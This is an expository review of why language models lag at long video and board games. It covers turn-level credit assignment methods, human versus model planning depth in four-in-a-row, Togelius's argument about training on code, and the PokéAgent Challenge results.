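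A language model might take ten seconds to reason about one move. At that speed, a run of 800 decisions takes more than two hours, and 13.8 million runs would occupy 10,000 copies of the model for about four months. Fable 5's first run in Pokémon FireRed cost 3.7 cents a turn. At that rate, the 1.3 billion decisions in AlphaDefect's smallest training budget would cost about $48 million. Developers pay less than the public price, and a model that already knows the rules should need far fewer games than a network that starts from nothing. But a few hundred games would still be too few to judge individual choices by their results.

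Reasoning adds to the problem. A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and training treats each token as a choice that may have helped or hurt. If every move takes 500 tokens, a run has 400,000 such choices and one result. The formula $4K$ then gives 1.6 million games. That figure is too pessimistic, since most tokens hardly matter and those that do matter work together, but it shows why a single reward at the end provides little training signal for a model that reasons at length.

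### Giving credit turn by turn

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several methods that use the final result to assign credit in more detail. One of them, GiGPO (2025), groups the moments when different attempts reached the same state and compares what happened next. This works like a search, with past attempts as the alternatives. It should work best where the same states recur. In Slay the Spire, two runs seldom reach the same position with the same deck, so there would be little to compare.

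*CAST* (2026) uses an external solver program to supply $V$ in the $\delta_t$ formula. In the puzzle games Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, the solver evaluates the position before and after each of the language model's moves, and the change becomes the credit for that move. In Sokoban, the solver immediately detects a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable, while a model without the solver may make dozens more moves before the attempt fails.

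CAST scored higher than the other trained methods on all three games, including at difficulty levels it had not practised. It reached the best score of DAPO, a standard method that learns from the final result, in roughly half the training steps. It also had the highest average score on two tasks outside its training, one of them the simulated shop WebShop. A learned value network kept much of the benefit, which matters because exact solvers exist only for fairly simple games. But the three games are much shorter than a run of Slay the Spire, and the results don't show how well a learned value network would work over hundreds of moves.

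*VETTA* (2026) addresses both levels of the problem by learning one value for each turn and another for each token, using a small network copied from the early layers of the model in training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that can read images, reached 84.9% success on Sokoban with sparse rewards and 80.7% with denser ones. Extra rewards along the way may add little once the value function is good, though the four-point difference could also be variation between training runs.

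More precise credit does not always help. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied agents that use software tools and receive a reward only when a program checks the final state, such as the contents of a database. Spreading that reward evenly over all turns worked better than concentrating it where progress seemed to happen. In 98% of attempts, the measure of progress changed at only one turn, the final write to the database, so a method that followed it would have ignored all the preparation before that. Games such as Slay the Spire give more frequent signs of progress, one for every floor, but as the two decks show, those can also be misleading.

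For tasks with no solver and no clear measure of progress, a language model can grade each turn. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one such method, TARL, which improved results on a benchmark of tool-using agents. If the grader gave higher scores to safe play, the model trained on those scores would learn to play safely.

### Diagnosing a loss during play

Credit assignment in training changes a network's weights. An agent that writes a note about why it lost a run is also assigning credit, but its weights stay the same, and it usually has one game to work from. It has to reason about causes, while Amber Eye's training didn't require a stated reason for any loss.

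When the cause of a loss is visible, an agent can learn from it much faster by reasoning than by policy gradient. After Opus 4.6 let the sandworm's timer run out, one sentence in its notes could have prevented a repeat. A policy-gradient learner would have to die to the sandworm many times, and survive it sometimes, before the right play became likely. But when the cause is a card taken 40 floors earlier, the agent cannot establish that from one record, because the record contains only one deck and one set of draws.

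An agent with a simulator can do better by replaying the position. Chen and colleagues did this to find out whether the Defect's late losses came from its deck or from its play. They took 241 runs that the network had lost to the final bosses and replayed those fights from the start with new random outcomes. The network won 41% of the replays, so in many of the lost runs the deck had been good enough to win. A solver that could see the coming draws won 79% from the same positions. An unknown part of that difference comes from seeing the draws, so we can't tell from it how many of the losses better play could have prevented.

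They had also suspected that the Defect was building poor decks, and tried five ways to improve its choices, including a reward for deck value. None helped, and forcing the network towards a particular type of deck lowered its win rate by 6 to 12 points. Even with a simulator and hundreds of lost games, a plausible diagnosis can be wrong, or can be right without helping to fix the problem. A language model that writes down why it lost usually can't test its explanation this way.

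Better credit assignment in training will not necessarily make a model better at these diagnoses. CAST rewards good moves in Sokoban, and a model can learn good moves without learning to explain a loss. A developer could train diagnosis directly by letting a model play several games in a row with notes and rewarding only the last game, much as EBR-bench scores its agents. The model would then benefit from finding the real cause of an early defeat, but the reward would come several games after the note that led to it.

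## How people plan and explore in games

Top human players of Slay the Spire do far better than language models at the hardest setting, though they must search far less than Amber Eye does. Psychologists have measured how far ahead people look in board games small enough to model closely, and in 2026 researchers tested language models on one of the same games.

### How far ahead people look

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory.

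A person's search is invisible, so the researchers wrote a program that searches in a roughly human way and adjusted its settings until its moves resembled a given player's. It chooses a move like this:

1. It rates a position by counting patterns for each side, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and adding up the counts with weights. It overlooks some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention, and adds random noise to the rating.
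2. It rates the position after each possible move and drops the moves that look poor.
3. It takes the best-looking move and rates the opponent's replies. The opponent will pick the reply that hurts most, so the move takes on the lowest of these ratings.
4. It returns to whichever line of play now looks best and extends that one. A move rated 2.3 might fall to 0.3 once the program sees the reply, and the search then turns to another move.
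5. It stops at a random point and plays the move with the best rating.

The planning depth is the length of the best line of play found by then, counting both players' moves. With settings fitted to each of 40 players, the program predicted 40.8% of the moves the researchers had left out of the fitting. It also predicted how long people thought and which squares they looked at, though less precisely.

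The fitted planning depth was usually 4 to 6 moves. Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Their planning depth rose by about one move. Deeper planning accounted for an estimated 36 of the 90 points, and overlooking fewer patterns accounted for 46. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth also rose by a little under one move over 100 games.

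Even an estimated depth of 4 to 6 may be too high. The program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and when the researchers gave it a more sensible stopping rule, the estimate fell. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies also suggest lower numbers.

Beginners seem to look even less far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variants of it, one round per game. They compared 9,892 moves with the predictions of two main programs. One looked a single move ahead and rated moves only by whether they helped the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. The other searched about five moves deep and used more refined ratings. On average, the simple program gave the moves people chose about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper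 one did. It was the best match in 37 of the 41 games, although deeper versions did about as well late in a game, when few squares were left. All the games were relatives of tic-tac-toe, so people may approach less familiar kinds of game differently.

### Language models on the same board

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, ran a four-in-a-row tournament between 27 language models. Fourteen of the models expose their full written reasoning, which gave the researchers 9,696 records of a model thinking about a move. They used GPT-5 to convert each record into a tree of the moves the model had considered, and checked a sample against trees made by people.

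The 14 models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, and the one that looked furthest ahead averaged 3.5. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. After the researchers accounted for the number of candidates, models that looked further ahead did no better.

The researchers then tested whether the deeper moves in these trees influenced the models' choices. They rated each position $s$ with a formula $h(s)$ much like the one in the human study, and blended that rating with what the tree showed further on:

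$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\, m(s)$$

Here $m(s)$ is the best value among the next positions if it is the player's turn and the worst if it is the opponent's. A move's value depends only on the ends of the lines when $\gamma = 1$, and only on the position right after the move when $\gamma = 0$. For every model, the value of $\gamma$ that best predicted its moves was close to zero. In the human study, a program that searched ahead predicted people's moves better than one that did not.

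For three models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. When they removed everything about the chosen move, the model changed its choice in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When they put back only the discussion of that move and its immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

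This is good evidence that the models didn't need the deeper analysis to choose the same move again, but weaker evidence that the analysis had never mattered. A model might work out five moves ahead that a square wins and then write that the square is strong. If the analysis were deleted, that remark could remain and lead the model to the same move. "Myopic" also sounds worse than it is, because the rating counts the opponent's unfinished lines, so a player who uses it already sees the reply that would complete one. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more.

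Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the comparison with people. The estimate of how far ahead people look comes from fitting a program to their moves, while the estimate for models comes from what they wrote. A model could look ahead without writing about it, and written reasoning is an unreliable record anyway. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained on a 3-by-3 board game that misstated which pieces were on the board while writing out a plan to force a win, yet chose the best move. In another position it counted two O's and one empty square, when there were one O and six empty squares, and again played the best move.

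On this evidence, the models chose moves much as human beginners do, and practised people looked perhaps two to four moves further ahead. That difference matters in four-in-a-row, but it can't explain months spent in Victory Road, because people don't finish a game of thousands of decisions by looking six moves ahead. Models can also search very deeply when they know the rules and can run code, as GPT-5.5 did in an ARC-AGI-3 maze.

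### Whether reasoning step by step is planning

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) disagree with part of this conclusion in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They argue that language models fail at long tasks because they pick the action that looks best now, and that better reasoning about each step will not fix this. They say an agent has to simulate the consequences of an action and use the result to reconsider its first choice.

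The researchers tested the idea on networks of linked facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent goes from the film to the director and then to a town. Every network contained a path to the answer, so a failure could not come from missing information. The researchers also identified "traps", first steps that scored well on immediate appeal but led somewhere much worse. In the director example, the link from the film to its country of production might be a trap.

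They compared four ways of choosing a step. The simplest took the step with the best immediate score. Beam search used the same scores to keep the eight best partial paths. Lookahead simulated two steps before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, simulated up to three steps many times and had a language model judge whole paths. It used those judgements to choose the first step, took it, and then planned again. The accuracy column covers the hardest of their three question sets, averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

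| Method | Fell for a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

When the researchers forced every method to start with a correct step, the differences between them disappeared, and when they forced every method to start with a trap, all of them failed. In these tasks, looking ahead helped almost entirely by improving the first decision.

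They also prove that an agent guided by immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly. The proof builds a world with two actions, in which the one with the higher score leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of any size. A second proof covers agents that look $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, where no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$. In the worst case, such an agent falls short of the best possible result by at least

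$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

because every reward can lie one step beyond the point where it stops looking. In a game of 800 decisions, an agent that looks five steps ahead could miss 133 rewards.

The second proof applies to people as well, but people can finish long games because their judgement of an action can take the future into account. The proofs assume a score that need not do so. If the score of each action equalled the best total result that could follow it, always taking the highest score would be perfect play. An experienced Slay the Spire player can't look 40 floors ahead, but knows that a deck without growing damage loses to the last bosses and rates cards accordingly. The value function in Amber Eye does the same job. An agent therefore needs either lookahead or good judgement of positions, and people in long games must rely heavily on judgement.

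The experiments also provide less evidence about long games than the paper's framing suggests. The hardest set of questions typically requires paths of only two to four links. The language models were versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which, unlike newer reasoning models, did not write at length about possible futures before acting. However, Chen, Li and colleagues' tournament suggests that writing about the future may not be enough, which supports part of the argument.

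The paper's test on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, counts against the claim that agents need an explicit search. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 61.3% of tasks when it acted step by step and 77.8% with FLARE's search. An agent that had learned through reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4%, about one task in 200 fewer than FLARE. Training seems able to replace the search, at least in tasks of this size.

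### Planning on a small budget

People manage with little search partly because they are selective about what they consider. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people evaluating a sequence of choices stopped thinking ahead as soon as they came to a large loss. They did this by reflex, even when it served them very badly, and a general dislike of losses did not explain it. This habit tends to make people miss plans that start with a sacrifice, so human players can make much the same error as a model that plays Slay the Spire too safely.

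People have other ways to limit planning that work better. In experiments designed to make planning visible, the rewards along a set of routes were hidden, and people had to click on a location and wait three seconds to see its reward. When large rewards could lie only at the ends of routes, people tended to check the ends first and work backwards. When the size of the reward did not depend on the location, they mostly kept checking whichever route looked best so far, and they stopped once one route was clearly ahead. They came close to the best possible trade-off between time and reward, though they were somewhat too inclined to plan forwards from the start.

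*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people adapt how far ahead they plan to the problem. In its puzzles, people trace a path across a grid on their phones, collecting gems without crossing any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, which require a plan that covers up to eight gems.

Thinking takes time and effort, so people drop thoughts that don't affect the decision. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that language models have no comparable pressure to stop writing about moves they will ignore. The tournament offers some support for this, but the researchers present it as one of several possible explanations. Another is that the models had learned not to trust their own predictions several moves ahead, in which case ignoring them was sensible.

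People can also simplify the task itself. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) propose in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people plan with a simplified picture of the task. Someone crossing a crowded room, for example, might plan around the two tables in the way and ignore the rest of the furniture. With fewer things to consider, even a short search can cover what matters. Standard accounts of planning instead assume that people have a complete picture of the task and take shortcuts while searching it.

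The game records suggest that language models can simplify, sometimes too much. In Pokémon, Claude Opus 4.5 treated items on the floor as worthless and overlooked the tree at Erika's gym. The harder skill is noticing when something left out has become relevant. People make such mistakes too, but in these runs the models took days to correct them.

Direct tests of whether simpler input helps models have had mixed results. GPT-5.5 scored higher in Earthborne Rangers when the harness cut its history earlier, but Fable 5 scored lower. Simplification is therefore a less well-supported difference between people and models than prior knowledge or exploration.

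### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know about the world. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids a monster and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions with a different appearance or different controls but the same layout and shortest solution. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

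| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
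| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| As in the third row, with dummy blocks hiding the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is saved people about two and a half minutes, and being able to tell which things were objects saved them more than three additional minutes. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

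The last version took longer than the separate delays combined would predict, which suggests that people can rely on one kind of cue when another is missing. The 20 minutes is probably an underestimate, because many players gave up and the researchers had to more than double the pay to keep others going.

People can learn a new game in an afternoon partly because games resemble things they already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues made the same point with a simpler game, comparing people with a learning program that lacked this knowledge. People finished the game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers disguised it. The program needed about 4 million for each version. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline also depends on prior knowledge, since its designers removed recognisable pictures but kept visible objects.

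Language models are less likely to lack this knowledge. They have read about keys, doors and ladders, and they often knew the plot of a game before playing it. But what they know can mislead them, as when GPT-5.5 played an ARC-AGI-3 game as if it were Breakout. People in Dubey's experiment were also misled, and took 42% longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks. But they worked out within minutes that the pictures were wrong, while GPT-5.5 scored 0% on that ARC-AGI-3 game. The main weakness of early 2026 models was probably in testing their beliefs and giving up the wrong ones.

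### Exploring with a purpose

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, studied how people learn a game's rules. Earlier Atari research had found that people play competently within minutes, while some reinforcement learning programs needed tens or hundreds of hours to reach the same level. In this study, 300 people each played 6 of 90 simple video games, in which every object was a block of plain colour. They knew only which keys worked, and most learned a game in a few hundred moves.

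The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{moves taken}}$$

In the game Bait, a player who wins all five levels in 1,000 moves has an efficiency of 0.005. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program, needed 250,000 moves to win two levels. Its efficiency at that point was about 1,600 times lower.

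To explain the human speed, the researchers built a program called EMPA that learns a game by forming a theory of it:

1. It considers possible rulebooks, each stating how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the game ends. It favours the rulebooks that best predict what it has seen.
2. It looks for pairs of object types that it has not yet seen touch, and makes a plan to bring them together.
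3. It uses the likeliest rulebook as a simulator and searches for a way to win, rewarding itself for intermediate goals and for getting closer to them.
4. It acts, compares the result with its theory and repeats the cycle.

With ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible rulebooks, but only 45 pairs of different kinds. If contact between two kinds always has the same effect, a few dozen well-chosen contacts can rule out nearly all the rulebooks. Random moves rarely produce a contact that requires fetching a key or crossing a road full of cars.

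EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than they were on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. Like people, EMPA took short, direct paths to objects it had not tried and touched deadly objects only a handful of times. When the researchers replaced its exploration with occasional random moves, it failed about as often as DDQN. Removing parts of its planner also made it fail on more games.

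EMPA had help that people did not. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it did not need to perceive them, and it considered only rulebooks written in the language the designers used to write the games. Agreement within a factor of ten is also loose. The study shows that this kind of exploration is enough to learn about as fast as people do. The similar paths suggest that people explore in a similar way, but other methods might produce the same paths.

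Language models often failed to explore this way. GPT-5 left most kinds of object untouched in *AgentOdyssey*, and Gemini often settled on an early strategy in OdysseyArena. Directed exploration is therefore the best-supported of the three differences, and it also fits what changed in 2026. Claude Fable 5 checked its own simulator of an ARC-AGI-3 game against its past moves, which is much of what EMPA does. By September, GPT-6 Astra was learning most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the human baseline.

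Poor exploration explains much less about Slay the Spire, where the cards state nearly all the rules. Deep search probably isn't the explanation either, since Chen, Li and colleagues cite research showing that people plan less when the environment is unpredictable. Van Opheusden's team suspects that experts in complex games rely on non-obvious features of a position that take long experience or teaching to learn. In the team's own game, the features were obvious enough that people in the laboratory started with roughly the right weights and did not improve them. Beginners at Slay the Spire don't know how much a growing card is worth, and the language models apparently didn't know either.

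## Code and games: what models are trained on

Experienced players know what a growing card is worth because they have played many runs, but language models have practised programming far more than any card game. In 2026 Julian Togelius, director of the Game Innovation Lab at New York University, used this difference to explain the gap in a paper with colleagues and in an interview about it.

### Togelius's argument

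The paper treats programming as a game that suits models. According to *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, code has clear rules and well-defined goals, testing and debugging give immediate feedback, and developers have trained models extensively on code. Togelius called coding a "well-behaved game" in his interview with Smith, *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*.

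Video games are much harder to learn from than code. The text that language models are trained on includes plenty of writing about games but few records of what a player saw and then did. Games also vary widely in their rules and goals. A program that learns one game by trial and error may fail when somebody changes the colours or moves the objects.

If models play badly only because they haven't practised, developers can fix that by having them practise. But if games have too little in common, practice on a hundred of them will do little for the next one. The paper leans towards the second explanation, arguing that closing the gap would probably take new architectures and new ways of learning. Togelius also applies it beyond language models: "We do not have general game AI."

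Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI system would have to beat every game in the top 100 of a store such as Steam or Apple's App Store, with no earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that researchers are "not even seriously attempting" this, and that a language model playing a game it hasn't seen faces "almost certain failure". *AI GameStore* (2026) comes closest to the proposal, with 100 games modelled on those in the same charts. But its episodes last two minutes, which is too short to show whether a model can learn a game over many hours.

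Popular Science understates how much faster people learn a game than a program does. It says a learning program needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out a new game in under ten hours. The program's figure seems to come from the experiment by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in which people finished the same game with less than a thousandth as many key presses.

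### The benchmark behind the verdict

NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, a short notice about the interview, reports that Togelius adapted a seven-year-old game benchmark for language models and quotes his verdict: "They absolutely suck. All of them." The benchmark is probably the one in *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote. It has 118 simple arcade-style games, including versions of Sokoban and Zelda. The model receives the board as text characters, along with the rules in plain English, its own position and the possible actions, so it doesn't need to read a picture or discover the rules.

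OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played each of 540 levels once and failed 477 of them. Only about half of its moves were useful, by a measure that excludes walking into walls and stepping back and forth. The models often misjudged where things were on the board. In a smaller comparison on six of the games, DeepSeek-R1 won 50% of its attempts at Sokoban and 54.5% at a navigation game called Escape. Two programs trained by reinforcement learning each won no more than 16% of their attempts at either game. Programs that search ahead were the most reliable overall. These results fit Togelius's view that the difficulty isn't confined to language models.

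These results don't show much about the models of 2026. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new. The harness also gave the models no memory of earlier moves. Li and colleagues left memory out because adding up to 20,000 tokens of history did not improve win rates in most games. But on ARC-AGI-3, keeping more information between moves raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points, so stronger models seem able to use history that mostly didn't help older ones.

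### What makes a task easy to train on

Reinforcement learning on a task works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the task many times, varying its choices.
2. A program scores each attempt.
3. The system puts the task back in its starting state, so that the attempts are comparable.
4. Training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The fewer actions there are between a mistake and the score, the more clearly the score identifies the mistake.
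5. The model moves on to other tasks of the same kind, since practising only one would mostly teach it the answer to that one.

A developer also needs a reason to pay for all this. The table compares programming with a long role-playing game such as Pokémon. The ratings are rough judgements.

| What training needs | Programming | Long role-playing game |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking | Strong: tests pass or fail | Strong: the console's memory records badges and events |
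| Cheap restarts | Strong: copy the original files back | Fair: a saved game reloads at once, but a full attempt can take 100 hours |
| Short feedback | Strong: the agent can run a test after every change | Weak: progress may take hundreds of actions to show |
| Abundant examples | Strong: huge amounts of public code | Weak: many written guides, few records of play |
| Commercial value | Strong: companies pay for the work itself | Weak: few people pay to have a game played for them |

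Code and games can both be checked automatically, but code gives faster and more detailed feedback. One commenter in *Why are large language models so terrible at video games?* (sxx0, 2026), a discussion thread about the interview, observed that "a failed test often points at the mistake", whereas most games show only that the result was bad. Games therefore have a credit assignment problem that programming largely avoids.

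Cost is less of an obstacle than it looks. Based on Qingze Hu's run of Pokémon FireRed, a thousand complete playthroughs would cost between $0.7 million and $5.8 million at public prices. A large AI company could afford that, but it would be a lot to spend on one game if the skill didn't carry over to others.

Developers may also be able to make up for the shortage of examples by generating new games. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model invent games and write the code for them, then trained programs to play them by self-play. They built this as a test of reasoning, but developers could use the same method to produce any number of practice games, though it suits short games much better than 100-hour ones.

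In a study described in the blog post *Low Impact Fruit*, recent models averaged about 50 of 350 points at Zork, a text adventure. This counts against the simpler explanation that several commenters in the thread preferred, that code is text and games are not.

### When a game judges the code

If feedback matters as much as Togelius believes, programming should get harder for models when the feedback gets worse. Game development is one way to examine this, because some faults appear only when somebody plays the game. In the interview, Togelius was puzzled that a model can write a playable game from a single prompt but can't play one. A single prompt is enough only for fairly simple games, though.

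In March 2026 METR had Claude Opus 4.6 recreate the poker-based card game Balatro as well as Slay the Spire, with much the same result. METR had noted that such games are especially easy for AI to recreate, since they already exist and convey most of what matters in text. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents 140 harder tasks, each requiring a complete game built in a real game engine. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 41.46%. The agents could often build a game that ran, but it didn't reliably have the mechanics, content and presentation the task asked for. They did better on mechanics than on the other two.

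By November the agents were still making mistakes they didn't notice. *GameSWE* (2026) tested agents on 150 programming tasks by running their code inside 12 live games, and the best agent solved 69.0%. Failures were concentrated where the new code interacted with the running game, and the agents' own checks often missed them.

These results fit the idea that models program best when a test exposes the fault, but they don't prove it, because neither benchmark includes equally difficult tasks with good tests. Large software projects fail in a similar place, where systems interact.

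### The PokéAgent Challenge

A competition held in the second half of 2025 allows a more direct comparison between practice and general ability. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 teams took part. In one part of the competition, programs fought Pokémon battles against each other, and in the other they raced through the opening of Pokémon Emerald.

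A battle lasts about 20 to 100 turns, with roughly nine options per turn. Each player picks a team in advance and sees the opponent's team only as it comes into play, so a good player has to guess what is hidden and also allow for luck. The organisers gave competitors records of more than 4 million human battles, which they had reconstructed from public replays, and 18 million battles between programs.

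The finals had sixteen places, eight for each of two sets of rules. Thirteen went to teams that extended the organisers' own players, which were trained with reinforcement learning. One went to an independent learning program, and two went to a search program called FoulPlay. No prompted language model qualified, although the organisers had tried to give language models a fair chance by describing the battle in text, providing a tool for searching ahead and, in one version, allowing almost unlimited time to think.

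The language models had surely read about each Pokémon's strengths and the damage formulas. They had far less practice using those facts against an opponent, which seems to be why they lost. But the winning programs are also a different kind of system that can only fight Pokémon battles, so the results don't isolate the effect of practice. A cleaner test would train a language model on the same 22 million records and measure how much the gap narrows.

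Teams finished the race by defeating the first gym leader. The game ran in real time, so slow thinking lowered a team's ranking. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished.

| Player | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Heatz, the winning team | 0:40 |
| Average human player | 1:22 |
| Best entry using only a prompted language model | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2:24 |
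| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Without a harness, the strongest models completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated moves that had failed and got stuck in conversations. The organisers also tried harnesses built for programming, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents in these harnesses lost track of their progress through the game, though the same models could finish in the organisers' harness, which supplied a path-finder, a separate agent for battles and a route plan.

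Karten and colleagues conclude that long games need different software from coding sessions. That supports the memory explanation at least as much as the training one, because the coding harnesses lacked a reliable record of progress. Ranking by time also understates the language models' skill somewhat. The team Deepest, which used a language model, came fifth by time but needed only 649 actions, against 1,608 for the winner. An action can contain several button presses, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

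The models of late 2025 needed an elaborate harness, but Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal one in June 2026.

The organisers also checked whether skill at ordinary tests predicts skill at battling. Across 83 models and 49 benchmarks, two underlying factors account for more than 90% of the variation in scores. For the 16 of those models that also had battle ratings, the same factors account for only 27% of the variation in those ratings. Karten and colleagues' description of battling as "nearly orthogonal" to standard benchmarks is too strong, though. The absolute rank correlation between battle ratings and a benchmark averaged 0.45, with a maximum of 0.77, whereas unrelated skills would average about 0.2 by chance with 16 models. Performance on ordinary tests seems to predict battling moderately well, but leaves a lot of room for practice to make a difference.

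### Playing through code

Heatz won the race by using a language model to divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each one. A neural network then learned to imitate the scripts, and reinforcement learning sped it up. The finished player ran much faster than a language model that had to reason about every move.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, apply the same strength to board and card games. When language models choose moves directly, they often make illegal ones and play without much strategy. In this method, the model instead translates the rulebook and some records of play into a Python program. A conventional search algorithm then uses this program to list the legal moves and look ahead. If the model mistranslates a rule, the search will plan for the wrong game.

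These successes fit the training explanation well, because the models did better once the game became a task developers had trained them for. The approach works best when a short program can capture the rules exactly, which may be why code helped models in ARC-AGI-3 but not noticeably in Earthborne Rangers.

### Training language models to play

The training explanation also predicts that a language model should improve with practice at games, and that some of the improvement should carry over to other games. In a small experiment, Lanxiang Hu's team trained a model on Sokoban and found that it also improved at Tetris, though much of that gain disappeared with a simpler prompt.

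*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of games. Its benchmark has 12 commercial games, including Pokémon Red, Minecraft, StarCraft II and Slay the Spire. To create training data, the researchers recorded stronger models, such as GPT-4o, playing all 12 and commenting on their own play. In one Super Mario example, Mario hasn't moved since the last action, and the model comments that bricks are in the way and he should jump higher. A smaller model then learns to produce the same comments and actions.

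Park and colleagues report that the smaller models improved, including in new situations in the same games and in scenarios outside the training material. This is encouraging evidence that game skill can transfer. But a model that learns by copying mostly acquires what its teacher already knows, so the result shows that small models can catch up with larger ones. It doesn't show whether practice would make the best models better at games nobody has taught them.

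Practice also seems to help with reading the screen. Before Fable 5 played FireRed from the picture alone, researchers had trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts images, to play games the same way. That makes it less likely that poor vision is built into language models.

The most ambitious attempt at general game skill is SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. It sees the screen, follows conversational instructions and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse. According to Popular Science, it can also play three-dimensional games it wasn't specifically trained on. But following instructions in a new game is easier than working out how to win it, so SIMA 2 is still far from passing Togelius's test.

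### Progress on games nobody had seen

The main objection to Togelius's account is that models have since improved at unfamiliar games. Discussion of the interview dates from the start of June 2026, when the best published scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the benchmark's secret games with OpenAI's own memory settings, and models had begun to learn from practice in the obscure Earthborne Rangers. "Almost certain failure", a fair description of models facing small unfamiliar games in the spring, was wrong by the autumn.

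The gains could come from models becoming better at learning in general, perhaps because developers trained them on longer tasks of many kinds, or from practice on games in the same style.

Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are short, have fixed rules and are easy to restart, while models remained far from mastering NetHack and the hardest setting of Slay the Spire. Undisclosed practice would produce this pattern, because games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are the easiest to practise on. General improvement would produce it too, because short games with fixed rules are also easier to learn. In either case, the stronger of Togelius's two claims looks doubtful, since the models either carried skill over from practised games to ones they hadn't seen or improved at games without practising them.

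OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how much their models practise on games. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes 15 years of Google DeepMind's work with games. The company has agreements with more than ten studios and is building a collection of games for research. Its newest project uses a private copy of EVE Online, a space game with a player-run economy, to study memory, learning without forgetting, and planning over weeks or longer. Moufarek and Bolton write that these tasks "may one day transfer" to real-world problems, but they don't say whether Google trains Gemini itself on games.

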